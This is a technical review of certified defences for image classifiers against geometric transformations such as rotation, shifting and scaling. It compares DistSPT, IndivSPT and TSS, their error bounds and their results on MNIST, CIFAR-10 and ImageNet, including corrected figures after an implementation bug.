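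For example, suppose the attacker shifts the row of pixels (0, 0, 1, 0, 0) right by some γ between 0.4 and 0.6 of a pixel, and the classifier then shifts it by another 0.5. The first two pixels stay black. The table gives the intervals for the other three.

| | Third pixel | Fourth pixel | Fifth pixel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shifted by γ, then by 0.5 | 0.2 to 0.3 | 0.4 to 0.6 | 0.2 to 0.3 |
| Shifted once by γ + 0.5 | 0 to 0.1 | 0.9 to 1 | 0 to 0.1 |
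| Largest possible difference | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.3 |

The largest differences give an ℓ2 norm of 0.73, so the composition error cannot exceed 0.73 for any γ in the range. The true maximum is 0.61, at γ = 0.5. The bound is too high because interval arithmetic treats pixel values as independent when they are not. For example, after both shifts the fourth pixel is the average of two values that always add up to 1, so it is 0.5 for every γ, but interval arithmetic gives a range of 0.4 to 0.6.

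Splitting the range reduces this slack. Computing the bound separately for γ from 0.4 to 0.5 and from 0.5 to 0.6, then taking the larger result, lowers the bound to 0.67. Using ten equal pieces lowers it to 0.62. DistSPT splits Γ in the same way. The bound holds for any number of pieces, but a finer split takes longer to compute.

The first step is to guess E. For the corrected results, the guess was somewhat above the largest bound computed for many random angles β on 1,000 images. On MNIST the largest error was 0.36 and E was set to 0.45. On CIFAR-10 the largest error was 0.51 and E was set to 0.55. On ImageNet the largest error was 0.91, and the experiments used E values of 0.95, 1.20 and 1.35. These errors are far below those for untreated images because the method first masks the corners and blurs the image.

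The second step tests the guess, using the Clopper–Pearson bound twice. For a single image, one draws 8,000 random angles β and counts how often the error stays within E for every attacker angle. The first Clopper–Pearson bound turns this count into a lower bound on the probability that E holds. The image passes if this lower bound is at least 1 − ρE, or 99.9%. At a 0.1% level of risk, a single failure is enough to reject the image. If E failed for more than 0.1% of angles, the chance of seeing no failures among 8,000 would be at most 0.034%, but the chance of seeing at most one could be about 0.3%.

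The test is repeated for 1,000 images, and the second Clopper–Pearson bound turns the number of passes into a lower bound on qE, the probability that a random image passes:

qE = P( an image x satisfies the requirement on E with failure probability ρE ).

This bound holds with 99.9% confidence. It cannot exceed 0.993 even if all 1,000 images pass, and it supports qE ≥ 0.99 only if at most one image fails. The experiments also correct for the chance that some images pass the inner test by luck.

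### One E for all images or one for each

The version of DistSPT described so far uses one E for all images from a data distribution. Its certified accuracy on test images is a distributional guarantee, and the error bound that each certificate relies on holds for a new image with probability at least qE.

Because this E is known before an image arrives, the method can also certify images that may already have been rotated. The classifier measures the votes on the received image x′ = T(x, γ), and E limits how far each rotated copy of x′ can be from a rotated copy of the unseen original x. If the radius is large enough to cover the attacker's range, g gives x and x′ the same class. On 100 MNIST images that an attacker had rotated by up to 30°, the method certified 91 as having the same class as their originals, and that class was correct. The certificate depends on E holding for the original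 image, which the classifier cannot check.

The second version of DistSPT computes a separate E for each test image. On MNIST and CIFAR-10, it takes the largest error over 100 random angles β and multiplies it by 1.1. It then tests this E on another 400 angles. If the error stays within E at all 400, the failure probability ρE is at most about 1.7%, with 99.9% confidence. The increase from 0.1% in the first version lowers the largest possible radius on MNIST from 57° to about 51°.

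An E computed for one image is usually much smaller than one that must cover nearly all images, so the network needs to tolerate less pixel noise. On CIFAR-10, the per-image E averages 0.34, compared with 0.55 for the shared bound. The certificates also don't depend on qE, because each has its own tested bound.

The price is that the calculation starts from the clean image, so the guarantee is purely distributional, like those from DeepG.

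A NeurIPS reviewer of the paper by Fischer and colleagues doubted that a guarantee over an unknown data distribution could be computed rigorously in practice. The Clopper–Pearson bound doesn't require knowing the distribution, but it requires the sampled images to be independent draws from it. This is a reasonable assumption for MNIST or CIFAR-10. But a bound estimated on one set of photographs may not hold for pictures from another camera, or for images chosen because they have a lot of fine texture.

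### Certified accuracy with a common E

The following table gives the results for the version with one E for all images. These results replace the figures in the NeurIPS paper, which contained an implementation error. The attacker's range is ±90° for MNIST and ±30° for the other datasets. Restricted ImageNet is a subset of ImageNet grouped into ten classes. The 0° column gives the share of images that g classifies correctly without abstaining.

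| Dataset | E | qE | Sampled angles | Base network accuracy | Certified at 0° | 10° | 20° | 30° | Seconds per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.45 | 0.99 | 200 | 98% | 89% | 88% | 87% | 85% | 21.6 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.55 | 0.99 | 50 | 56% | 31% | 28% | 25% | 19% | 89.8 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.55 | 0.99 | 200 | 56% | 32% | 30% | 28% | 25% | 351.5 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 1.20* | 0.97 | 50 | 78% | 74% | 72% | 68% | 61% | 100.7 |
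| Restricted ImageNet | 1.35* | 0.99 | 50 | 78% | 64% | 62% | 56% | 50% | 100.1 |
| ImageNet | 0.95* | 0.75 | 50 | 38% | 30% | 24% | 18% | 12% | 100.2 |
| ImageNet | 1.20* | 0.97 | 50 | 38% | 23% | 19% | 13% | 9% | 100.7 |
| ImageNet | 1.35* | 0.99 | 50 | 38% | 16% | 12% | 8% | 6% | 100.4 |

*\* Estimated with random attacker angles instead of a bound over all of them.*

On MNIST, the certified accuracy is still 75% at 50°. The figures for g come from 1,000 test images, so sampling error can be up to about three percentage points either way. The running times are for a machine with two graphics cards. Certifying a CIFAR-10 image needed 750,000 network calls with 50 angles and three million with 200. Using 200 angles instead of 50 helped mainly at 30°, where 50 angles leave room for only one lost vote.

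The three ImageNet rows show the tradeoff in choosing E. A smaller E certifies more images, but the bound fails for more of them. At E = 0.95, the bound may fail for a quarter of all images, and these could be the same images that receive certificates. Subtracting 1 − qE from the certified accuracy accounts for this worst case. At 30°, the subtraction reduces 12% to zero at E = 0.95, 9% to 6% at E = 1.20, and 6% to 5% at E = 1.35. This is pessimistic, since the failures are unlikely to fall only on certified images, but by this measure E = 1.20 is the best of the three at every angle.

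### Certified accuracy with an E for each image

The second version gave these results:

| Dataset | Attacker's range | Angle noise σγ | Sampled angles | Average E | Certified at 0° | 10° | 20° | 30° | Seconds to find E | Seconds for smoothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | ±50° | 30° | 200 | 0.34 | 93% | 92% | 91% | 90% | 53.3 | 20.6 |
| CIFAR-10 | ±30° | 40° | 50 | 0.34 | 35% | 30% | 27% | 22% | 81.8 | 91.7 |
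| CIFAR-10 | ±10° | 10° | 50 | 0.34 | 43% | 37% | – | – | 51.1 | 92.8 |
| ImageNet | ±30° | 30° | 50 | 0.86* | 31% | 25% | 17% | 11% | 73.6† | 100.5 |
| ImageNet | ±30° | 30° | 200 | 0.86* | 32% | 29% | 22% | 16% | 73.6† | 396.5 |

*\* Estimated with random attacker angles. † On a server with 128 threads.*

On MNIST, this version also certified 82% at 50°, compared with 75% for the common E. Elsewhere, the gains for rotation are modest. On ImageNet with 50 angles, the results are close to those for a common E of 0.95, but without the 25% risk that the bound fails. Finding E for an ImageNet image would have taken 766 seconds on the machine used for the other experiments, several times as long as the smoothing itself.

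Using a separate E made a larger difference for shifts on MNIST. Certified accuracy for shifts of up to √2 pixels was 49% with a common E of 0.65 and 85% with separate values averaging 0.56, although the second experiment also used a different level of noise on the shifts. The construction should also apply to scaling, but Fischer, Baader and Vechev's image experiments cover only rotations and shifts.

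On the smaller datasets, DistSPT does not clearly improve on DeepG. For ±30° rotations on MNIST, it certified 85% to 90%, against 87% for DeepG. Fischer and colleagues note that further refinement could raise DeepG's figure to 97% but would take longer. On CIFAR-10, DistSPT did worse than DeepG for ±10° (at most 37%, against 62.5%) but better for ±30° (19% to 25%, against 10.6%). The networks differ, so these figures compare whole systems, not just proof methods. DistSPT's main advantage is that it also works with ResNet-50 on large photographs.

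### Random attacks on ImageNet

The results for ImageNet and Restricted ImageNet are less well supported than the others. Interval arithmetic over the whole range Γ required too much computation for many large images, so the experiments used the worst of ten random angles instead of the worst attacker angle. Sampling ten angles can miss an error that exceeds E only in a narrow range of angles.

Formally, these certificates hold only against an attacker who also picks angles at random, for example by trying ten and keeping the worst. An attacker who searches systematically could find an angle at which the composition error exceeds E, which the proof does not cover. Fischer and colleagues state this restriction. They add that the interval method could be used on ImageNet with enough computing power, and that it gave similar values where they tried it. This similarity makes a large underestimate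 of E less likely, but it does not prove the bound.

Li and colleagues describe DistSPT as not tight enough to handle ImageNet, and they list its 16% at ±30° as a result against "a certain random attack". They had an interest in the comparison because they were presenting their own method, but their description of the guarantee matches the original paper's. The MNIST and CIFAR-10 results do not have this limitation, because their bounds cover every angle in the range.

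### The base network as the limit

Fischer and colleagues conclude that the main limit is the base classifier's robustness to changes in pixel values, not image size. Their evidence is a comparison of ImageNet and Restricted ImageNet, whose photographs are the same size. Both experiments used E = 1.20, the same pixel noise and the same number of samples, but certified accuracy at 30° was 61% on Restricted ImageNet and only 9% on ImageNet. Telling ImageNet's thousand classes apart is harder than telling Restricted ImageNet's ten apart, especially when 99.2% of the noisy copies have to agree.

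The columns for 0° support this diagnosis. With 200 angles on CIFAR-10, accuracy falls from 56% for the base network to 32% at 0°, where the certificate doesn't yet cover any rotation. Extending the certificate to 30° lowers accuracy by only another seven points. Some of the first drop comes from the random rotations rather than the pixel noise, since g has to classify randomly rotated copies even at 0°. But a vote over rotations alone, without the inner layer, had classified 85% of CIFAR-10 images correctly under attack, though with an ordinary network and no guarantee.

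The base networks had already lost much of their accuracy in training. Fischer, Baader and Vechev trained them on rotated images with pixel noise, using a method by Salman and colleagues that also searches for the most harmful perturbations. The resulting ImageNet network classified 38% of clean images correctly, compared with 76% for the standard network. Training took 90 passes through the dataset, each lasting about two and a half hours on six graphics cards.

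A smaller E allows training with less noise. In the version with a separate E for each image, the CIFAR-10 network was trained with noise of 0.12 instead of 0.25, and its accuracy on clean images rose from 56% to 76%. Certified accuracy rose much less, from 31% to 35% at 0° and from 19% to 22% at 30°, both with 50 angles. A more accurate network helps little if its answers still change too often under the inner layer's noise.

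The required E depends on the resampling method. Bicubic interpolation, which computes each new pixel from the sixteen surrounding ones, needs E = 0.5 on MNIST, hardly more than bilinear interpolation. In a test on 100 MNIST images, the number certified at 30° fell only from 91 to 90. But E doubles to 1.10 on CIFAR-10 and rises to 2.50 on ImageNet, both more than the networks could tolerate. Keeping the bilinear bounds of 0.55 and 1.20 would lower qE to 0.27 and 0.28, so the bounds could fail for almost three quarters of the images.

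Audio volume changes, where rounding is the only source of error, are at the other extreme. In an experiment with one-second recordings of spoken commands, E was 0.005. The base network classified 93 of 100 recordings correctly, and the certified accuracy was 92% for changes of up to 1 decibel, 89% for 2 and 83% for 3. The inner layer barely reduced accuracy here, although qE was only about 0.75 and the experiment assumed the confidence in E without computing it.

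## 2020: certifying an image that has already been rotated

DistSPT relies on a common bound E, which may not hold for the unseen original x of a received image x′ = T(x, γ). Fischer and colleagues therefore developed a third method, IndivSPT, which computes a bound from the received image itself and makes no assumption about the distribution of images.

### A set of possible originals

As in DistSPT, g classifies x′ by a vote over copies rotated by random angles β. The inner classifier h must give each copy T(x′, β) the same class as T(x, β + γ), which is the original image resampled only once.

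E therefore has to bound the distance

‖T(x′, β) − T(x, β + γ)‖₂.

The classifier can compute the first of these two images exactly. The second depends on the unknown x and γ, so IndivSPT replaces x with the set of all images that a rotation in Γ could have turned into x′:

X = { x : T(x, γ) = x′ for some γ in Γ }.

Since the true original is in X, a bound that holds for every image in X and every angle in Γ also holds for the true original and its angle. X is too complicated to compute exactly, so IndivSPT encloses it by giving each pixel of the original an interval of possible values. It then uses interval arithmetic to rotate these intervals by β + γ and bound the distance, much as DistSPT does for a known image. The intervals do not depend on β, so the method computes them once and reuses them for every random angle.

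### Solving for one pixel

Each pixel of x′ is a weighted average of four neighbouring pixels of x. Suppose the received pixel has the value v, and an unknown original pixel p contributed to it with weight w. The other three weights add up to 1 − w. Since the other three pixels lie between 0 and 1, together they contributed between 0 and 1 − w. Solving for p gives

1 − (1 − v)/w ≤ p ≤ v/w.

With w = 0.5, a received value of 0.9 means p is at least 0.8. A received value of 0.5 allows any p from 0 to 1.

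The weight depends on the angle, which is known only to lie within a range. The computation therefore takes four steps for each unknown pixel:

1. Rotate the coordinates of a nearby received pixel back through all angles in the range. The resulting positions form a short arc, which the method encloses in a rectangle.
2. Find where this rectangle overlaps the four grid cells that meet at the unknown pixel, and apply the formula in each of these cells. Both limits become looser as w falls, so it is enough to use the corner of the overlap furthest from the unknown pixel, where w is smallest.
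3. Join the intervals from the different cells into the smallest interval that contains them all, because the received value could have come from any of these cells.
4. Repeat this for the other received pixels nearby and intersect the results, because all their constraints hold at once. Finally, intersect with [0, 1].

If the rectangle extends beyond the four cells, the received pixel might not depend on the unknown pixel. The smallest weight is then 0, and the received pixel does not constrain the unknown one.

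Fischer and colleagues give an example with an MNIST digit and angles between 23° and 26°. The origin is at the centre of the image, and the pixels have odd coordinates. The unknown pixel is at (3, 3), and one of the received pixels that constrain it is at (5, 1). Rotating (5, 1) back through this range of angles gives a rectangle from 4.06 to 4.21 horizontally and from 2.85 to 3.11 vertically. The rectangle extends slightly beyond the arc of possible positions because interval arithmetic treats the sine and cosine of the angle as independent.

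The rectangle crosses the grid line at height 3, so it overlaps two cells. In the upper cell, the furthest corner is (4.21, 3.11), and the weight of the unknown pixel there is

(5 − 4.21)/2 × (5 − 3.11)/2 ≈ 0.37.

In the lower cell, the furthest corner is (4.21, 2.85), and the weight is again about 0.37. The published limits imply that the received pixel has a value of about 0.9. The unknown pixel is then at least 0.73 if the value came from the upper cell, or 0.72 if it came from the lower one. Both upper limits exceed 1, so they are cut to 1. The two intervals together cover [0.72, 1], and the other received pixels narrow this to [0.73, 1].

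### Refinement and splitting

The first pass assumes the neighbours of each unknown pixel could have any value in [0, 1], even when it finds narrower intervals for them. IndivSPT therefore repeats the calculation using the intervals from the previous pass. The furthest corner no longer always gives the widest interval, so each repetition checks all four corners of every overlap and joins the results.

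A single row of pixels shows how much this can help. Shifting (0, 0, 1, 0, 0) right by half a pixel gives (0, 0, 0.5, 0.5, 0). Suppose we know only the shifted row and the size of the shift. A black pixel in the shifted row can only be the average of two black pixels, so the first pass settles every original pixel except the third. That pixel could still have any value, because a gray of 0.5 can come from a white pixel on either side. The second pass uses its black neighbours to find that it must be 1, which recovers the original row exactly.

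If one knows only that the shift was between 0.4 and 0.6 of a pixel, the second pass confines the third pixel to [0.83, 1]. Splitting the range of shifts helps further. A shift between 0.4 and 0.45 can be ruled out because it would require the third pixel to be at least 1.11, which is impossible. IndivSPT splits the range of angles in the same way and discards every piece that leaves some pixel with an empty interval. Discarding these pieces saves much of the computing time and narrows down the angle the attacker used.

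To measure the effect of refinement, Fischer and colleagues rotated 20 MNIST images by three random angles each and computed the inverse for a range of ±10°. The first few repetitions of the refinement reduced the bound on the composition error considerably, and later ones reduced it only a little more. Since an extra repetition took almost no time, they used ten in the main experiments.

### Results on MNIST

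For the main experiments, Fischer and colleagues attacked each test image three times, using the same search over 100 random transformations as for BaseSPT.

| | Rotations up to ±10° | Shifts up to ±1 pixel in each direction |
|---|---|---|
| Attacked images | 3,000 | 300 |
| Classified correctly | 82% | 75% |
| Certified to have the same class as the original | 81% | 59% |
| Seconds to bound the error | 0.26 | 14.14 |
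| Seconds for smoothing | 25.03 | 19.89 |

Bounding the error takes longer for shifts because the method can rule out fewer parts of the range.

In both experiments E started at 0.45 and the pixel noise σδ was 0.3, so at least 93.3% of the noisy copies of a rotated image had to get the same class. For rotations, the method tested E at 500 random angles for each received image. If the bound holds at all 500, the failure probability ρE is at most about 1.4%. An image whose inverse is too loose fails this test more often, which reduces its radius or prevents a certificate.

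For rotations, nearly as many images were certified as were classified correctly. The outer layer's certificate was easy to obtain because the noise on the angle was 30° and the radius only had to reach 10°. Even with ρE at 1.4%, the lower bound on the winning class's share of votes only has to be about 64%. Most of the loss in accuracy therefore comes from the pixel noise.

DistSPT with a common E certified 91 of 100 attacked MNIST images for the much wider range of ±30°, with slightly less pixel noise. IndivSPT is less accurate and covers a narrower range, but its bound does not depend on the original being a typical MNIST digit.

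The 59% certification rate for shifts is too high for the attacker's full range. Fischer and colleagues counted an image as certified if its radius was at least 1 pixel, but the attacker could shift an image by one pixel both horizontally and vertically, a total distance of 1.41 pixels. Covering these diagonal shifts would raise the required share of votes from about 75% to 83%, before the correction for ρE.

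These figures replace those in the NeurIPS version, which the implementation error also affected. In that version, Fischer and colleagues reported 98% accuracy for rotations, with certificates for 76% of the correctly classified images, or 74% of all images. For shifts, they reported 71% accuracy, with certificates for 88% of the correctly classified images. The settings also changed between versions, so the differences do not measure the effect of the error alone.

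Both versions mask the edges of the image and blur it before classification. The mask is essential even for MNIST, because the received image contains no information about pixels of the original that left the frame. Those pixels keep the full interval [0, 1], and a further rotation could bring them back into view. Without the blur, the certification rate fell to 11%.

### Failure on photographs

On ImageNet, IndivSPT produced estimates of E of around 40, while Fischer and colleagues put the largest manageable value at about 2. With 2,500 noisy copies per angle, tolerating an error of 40 would require pixel noise with a standard deviation of about 15, on a scale where the range from black to white is 1.

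The inverse computation loses the precision. DistSPT starts from the original image, and its largest composition error on ImageNet was 0.91. Interval arithmetic gave similar values where Fischer and colleagues tried it. Rotating a known image and comparing the results therefore cannot account for most of the 40.

The formula for a single pixel suggests why photographs are harder than digits. A received value v raises the lower limit on p above 0 only if v is greater than 1 − w, and brings the upper limit below 1 only if v is less than w. Where a received pixel falls midway between four original pixels, w is 0.25, so only values below 0.25 or above 0.75 narrow the range of p. MNIST digits are mostly black and white, and their black background gives the refinement narrow ranges to start from. A photograph has many intermediate values, which can leave whole groups of neighbouring pixels at [0,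 1], with no narrower range for the refinement to use.

Some of this uncertainty would remain even with a better algorithm, because shifting an image by half a pixel or shrinking it can turn alternating black and white pixels into uniform gray.

Large images require a much finer split of the range of angles. The ImageNet experiments used photographs whose shorter side was 512 pixels. In such an image, a 3° range moves a point at the middle of an edge along an arc of about 13 pixels, compared with 0.7 of a pixel in an MNIST image. If the arc is longer than the neighbouring grid cells, a received pixel gives no constraint.

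Even so, a person can easily recognize the refined inverse of an ImageNet photograph. Fischer and colleagues say a neural network could too, which they consider promising for the algorithm. But a certificate must account for every combination of pixel values within the intervals. An ℓ2 distance of 40 corresponds to errors of 0.5 in 6,400 colour values, or about 4% of the values in a 224×224 colour image, while a distance of 2 allows such errors in only 16 values. The poorly recovered pixels form a circular pattern. The usual mask blacks out everything outside a centred circle. Replacing it with one that hides these areas was partly successful, but the paper gives no certified accuracy for this variant.

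Changes in audio volume avoid the problem because they involve no interpolation. Fischer and colleagues computed the inverse for 100 recordings after volume changes of up to about 1 decibel. The error bound was at most 0.0055 for 92 of them, close to the 0.005 allowed in the DistSPT audio experiment. It was far larger for the other eight because amplification had pushed parts of the signal beyond the 16-bit range, and clipping had destroyed those values.

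The inverse algorithm is also specific to bilinear interpolation. Fischer and colleagues expect that one could adapt it to other resampling methods, but they did not do so.

Two later verifiers that bound pixel values start from a given image, as DeepG does, and do not reconstruct the possible originals of an image that someone has already transformed. *Provable Defense Against Geometric Transformations* (2022) splits the range of transformation parameters into small pieces, computes an interval for every pixel of the transformed image in each piece, and passes these intervals through the network. The 2026 verifier of Cohen and colleagues uses linear bounds instead and assumes that the network classifies the starting image correctly.

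## 2021: certified accuracy on rotation and scaling, and the corrected results

Li and colleagues' method, also called TSS, does not smooth over random rotations or scalings. Its classifier only adds pixel noise to the image it receives, so it never resamples that image. To certify a range of rotations or scalings, TSS samples many of them and uses the pixel noise to certify an ℓ2 radius around each sampled image. Each radius must be larger than the coverage distance, which is the largest ℓ2 distance from any transformed image in the range to the nearest sampled one. To bound the coverage distance, TSS measures distances at additional points between the sampled parameters and uses a Lipschitz bound to limit how much they can change from one point to the next.

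Li and colleagues tested TSS on 500 test images each from MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. For every sampled angle or scaling factor, they computed the radius from at most 10,000 noisy copies, at 99.9% confidence. The procedure stops early once the radius is provably large enough, and it stops processing an image at the first angle that fails. With 500 images, sampling error can shift a certified accuracy of 30% by about four points either way.

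Li and colleagues trained the base classifiers on randomly transformed images with added pixel noise, using an extra loss term that favors consistent predictions across noisy copies of the same image. They trained the MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks from scratch and fine-tuned existing networks for ImageNet. They did not tune the training or the noise levels to maximize certified accuracy.

### Certified accuracy and run times

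| Transformation | Dataset | Range | Pixel noise σ | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack | Certified accuracy | Seconds per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rotation | MNIST | ±50° | 0.12 | 99.4% | 98.2% | 97.4% | 20 |
| Rotation | CIFAR-10 | ±10° | 0.05 | 83.2% | 76.4% | 70.6% | 53 |
| Rotation | CIFAR-10 | ±30° | 0.05 | 82.6% | 69.2% | 63.6% | 141 |
| Rotation | ImageNet | ±30° | 0.5 | 46.2% | 37.8% | 30.4% | 2,358 |
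| Scaling | MNIST | ±30% | 0.12 | 99.4% | 99.2% | 97.2% | 18 |
| Scaling | CIFAR-10 | ±30% | 0.12 | 79.8% | 67.0% | 58.8% | 42 |
| Scaling | ImageNet | ±30% | 0.5 | 50.8% | 36.4% | 26.4% | 1,201 |

One of the paper's tables gives 99.0% for scaling on MNIST, but four others give 97.2%.

The accuracy-under-attack column gives the lowest figure from three attacks, each with 100 random starting points per image. Li and colleagues drew the parameters uniformly in one attack and favoured the ends of the range in another. The third attack starts like the second, then takes ten steps towards parameters that lower the classifier's confidence in the right answer. Each step is a tenth of the range (6° for rotations within ±30°). Since the angles that cause errors can be scattered, these attacks may miss some.

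Accuracy under attack is an upper limit on the accuracy that any proof could certify for the same classifier. For rotations on ImageNet, a perfect proof could add at most 7.4 points to the certified accuracy of 30.4%. It could add at most 5.6 points for rotations of ±30° on CIFAR-10 and 10 points for scaling on ImageNet.

Certified accuracy fell gradually outside the range for which Li and colleagues trained the networks. For rotations on CIFAR-10, it was 57.6% at ±40°, 48.2% at ±50° and 37.4% at ±60°. For scaling on CIFAR-10, it fell from 58.8% at ±30% to 43.4% at ±50%.

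TSS can also cover an attacker who combines rotation with other changes. When the attacker could rotate an image by up to 30° in either direction and change its brightness by up to 20%, certified accuracy was 61.4% on CIFAR-10 and 26.8% on ImageNet. When the attacker could also add any pixel change with an ℓ2 norm of up to 0.05, certified accuracy fell to 55.2% and 26.6%. The drop is small on ImageNet because 0.05 is small compared with the radii that the method already needs there.

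Certifying one ImageNet image for rotation takes 2,358 seconds, or about 39 minutes. Certifying all 500 images one after another would take about two weeks on Li and colleagues' machine, which had one graphics card. DistSPT needed about 400 seconds for smoothing with 200 angles, plus 766 seconds to find E, on a machine with two graphics cards.

### Noise level and number of samples

TSS needs enough pixel noise for the radius around each sampled image to exceed the coverage distance. With 10,000 noisy copies and a 0.1% risk of error, the radius cannot exceed 3.2σ, even if every copy gets the same label. Li and colleagues compared three noise levels on ImageNet, using the same σ for training and certification:

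| Pixel noise σ | Largest possible radius | Rotation: clean accuracy | Rotation: certified | Scaling: clean accuracy | Scaling: certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.8 | 55.6% | 9.8% | 58.8% | 7.2% |
| 0.50 | 1.6 | 46.2% | 30.4% | 50.8% | 26.4% |
| 1.00 | 3.2 | 32.2% | 20.0% | 33.8% | 17.4% |

At σ = 0.25, the network classifies more images correctly, but its radii are often too small to cover the gaps between sampled images. At σ = 1.00, the radii can be twice as large as at 0.50, but the classifier labels only about a third of the clean images correctly and cannot certify the rest.

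The choice of σ matters much less on the smaller datasets. For ±30° rotations on CIFAR-10, certified accuracy was 63.6% at σ = 0.05, 62.0% at σ = 0.09 and 59.0% at σ = 0.12. The largest possible radius at σ = 0.05 is 0.16, so the coverage distance was below 0.16 for every image that TSS certified with that σ. On ImageNet, TSS needed ten times as much noise as this.

Li and colleagues also varied the number of samples and found a tradeoff between tightness and efficiency. Placing the sampled angles closer together reduces the coverage distance, but the network has to process noisy copies of the image at each additional angle. In one CIFAR-10 setting with 556 angles, certifying an image without early stopping took up to 5.56 million network calls. Checking more points between the sampled angles also tightens the calculated coverage distance, and it takes much less computation because it doesn't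 use the network.

More computing time might therefore improve accuracy on ImageNet somewhat. If the angles were close enough together for σ = 0.25 to suffice, the classifier could start from a clean accuracy of 55.6% instead of 46.2%.

### The loss of accuracy on clean images

The undefended ImageNet network classified 74.4% of clean test images correctly, compared with 46.2% for the TSS rotation model and 50.8% for the scaling model. On CIFAR-10, accuracy fell from 88.6% to 82.6% for the ±30° rotation model and to 79.8% for the scaling model. On MNIST, accuracy did not fall.

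Smoothing reduces accuracy less for brightness changes than for rotation and scaling. Brightness changes involve no interpolation, so TSS smooths over the brightness itself and needs no pixel noise. Its ImageNet model for brightness changes of up to 40% had a clean accuracy of 72.2% and certified 70.0% of images. Most of the loss for rotation and scaling therefore probably comes from the pixel noise used to cover the gaps between sampled images, although the rotation model also has to recognize rotated photographs.

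The loss cancels the benefit against actual attacks on ImageNet. When Li and colleagues attacked with random rotations within ±30°, the undefended network classified 40.0% of images correctly, slightly more than the 37.8% for TSS. Their strongest attack on the undefended network reduced its accuracy to 37.0%, about the same as TSS. For scaling, the undefended network did better, with 49.8% accuracy under the strongest attack compared with 36.4% for TSS.

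Li and colleagues explain this by noting that rotation or scaling alone does little damage to an undefended ImageNet network, while certification lowers clean accuracy. When the attacker could also change the brightness by up to 20%, accuracy under rotation fell to 21.2% for the undefended network and 36.8% for TSS. On the smaller datasets, TSS was far more accurate even without brightness changes. On CIFAR-10, for rotations within ±30°, TSS scored 69.2% and the undefended network scored 21.4%.

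Some of that gain probably comes from training on rotated images, which the undefended networks had not seen. Engstrom and colleagues reached 76.3% on CIFAR-10 with such training alone, when tested with a search over 31 angles. TSS adds a proof for 63.6% of the images, which training alone cannot provide.

### Comparison with DistSPT and DeepG

Li and colleagues compare TSS with several earlier methods, including DistSPT, which adds pixel noise to tolerate the composition error, and DeepG, which encloses the rotated images between linear bounds:

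| Transformation and range | Dataset | TSS | DistSPT | DeepG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rotation, ±50° | MNIST | 97.4% | 82% | at most 85.8%* |
| Rotation, ±10° | CIFAR-10 | 70.6% | 37% | 62.5% |
| Rotation, ±30° | CIFAR-10 | 63.6% | 22% | 10.6% |
| Rotation, ±30° | ImageNet | 30.4% | 16%† | – |
| Scaling, ±30% | MNIST | 97.2% | – | 85.0% |
| Scaling, ±30% | CIFAR-10 | 58.8% | – | 0.0% |
| Scaling, ±30% | ImageNet | 26.4% | – | – |

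*\* Result for ±30°, which is an upper limit for ±50°. † Against random attacks only.*

TSS has the highest certified accuracy in every row, and its ImageNet certificates cover every angle in the range. But the table compares complete systems, so it does not show how much of the advantage comes from certifying sampled images instead of tolerating the composition error.

Computing time affected DeepG's results. Li and colleagues ran DeepG on its published networks, with settings adjusted so that each image took about 1,000 seconds. This gave a certified accuracy of 85.8% on MNIST for rotations of ±30°, but Fischer and colleagues say that refining DeepG's bounds can raise this to 97%. DeepG's certificates are also deterministic, whereas those of TSS have a small chance of being wrong.

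TSS could also use much larger networks than DeepG, which used small ones trained for easy verification. This is an advantage of smoothing that DistSPT shares, so it cannot explain why TSS does better than DistSPT.

For DistSPT, Li and colleagues took the published results for the version with a separate E for each image, because its goal and test procedure match theirs. These are not always DistSPT's best results. The 22% for CIFAR-10 comes from an experiment with 50 random angles, while the version with a common E reached 25% with 200 angles. Using the 25% instead would hardly narrow the gap with 63.6%.

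The amount of pixel noise better indicates where the gap comes from. For ±30° on CIFAR-10, DistSPT used σ = 0.20 to tolerate an average E of 0.34, and TSS used σ = 0.05. Even at 0°, DistSPT certified 35% of images, while TSS classified 82.6% of clean images correctly, so most of the difference at ±30° is already present at 0°.

On ImageNet, TSS's advantage over DistSPT is much smaller in percentage points. TSS used slightly more noise there (0.5 against 0.4), so a lower noise level cannot explain the advantage. Training may explain it, because DistSPT's base networks learned from adversarial examples while TSS used the consistency term. Another possible reason is that DistSPT's classifier has to vote over randomly rotated images even if the input is upright. Running both methods with the same trained network would show how much each difference matters.

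The table omits IndivSPT because it gives individual guarantees, whereas TSS, DeepG and this version of DistSPT give only distributional ones.

### The corrected 2020 results

The DistSPT figures in this comparison are corrected. TSS lead authors Maurice Weber and Linyi Li found an implementation bug that had affected the DistSPT and IndivSPT results in the NeurIPS 2020 paper. Fischer and colleagues fixed it, published new figures and thanked Weber and Li, but did not describe the bug.

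The next table compares the share of images that DistSPT certified at all, which means with any radius above zero:

| Experiment | NeurIPS version | Corrected version |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST, rotation | 97% | 89% |
| CIFAR-10, rotation, 50 angles | 54% | 31% |
| CIFAR-10, rotation, 200 angles | 56% | 32% |
| Restricted ImageNet, rotation, E = 1.20 | 73% | 74% |
| ImageNet, rotation, E = 1.20 | 23% | 23% |
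| MNIST, shifts | 95% | 64% |

These changes can't be attributed to the bug alone, because Fischer and colleagues also used different networks, error bounds and sample sizes. On MNIST, for example, they increased the number of noisy copies per angle from 200 to 10,000, and the time per image rose from 2.6 to 21.6 seconds.

The old CIFAR-10 result looks surprising in hindsight because far more images passed than in the corrected experiment, despite a stricter requirement. With E = 0.77 and pixel noise of 0.25, an angle could count as a vote only if the base classifier gave the same class to at least 99.9% of the noisy copies. The corrected experiment requires only 96.7%. The old base network was more accurate on clean images (72% against 56%), which may explain some of the difference.

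The correction hardly changed the ImageNet figures, but the error bound behind them holds for fewer images than first reported. Fischer and colleagues originally reported that E = 1.20 was valid for at least 99% of images. The corrected figure is 97%, and reaching 99% requires E = 1.35, which certifies fewer images.

In the list of contributions in their introduction, Fischer and colleagues lowered the certified accuracy on Restricted ImageNet for rotations of up to ±30° from 73% to 50%. Some of this drop comes from a change in what was counted rather than from the bug. The 73% included images with certificates of any radius. A quarter of those certificates had a radius of about 12° or less, so at most 55% of images could have had certificates for the full ±30°. The 50% includes only images whose certificates reach 30°.

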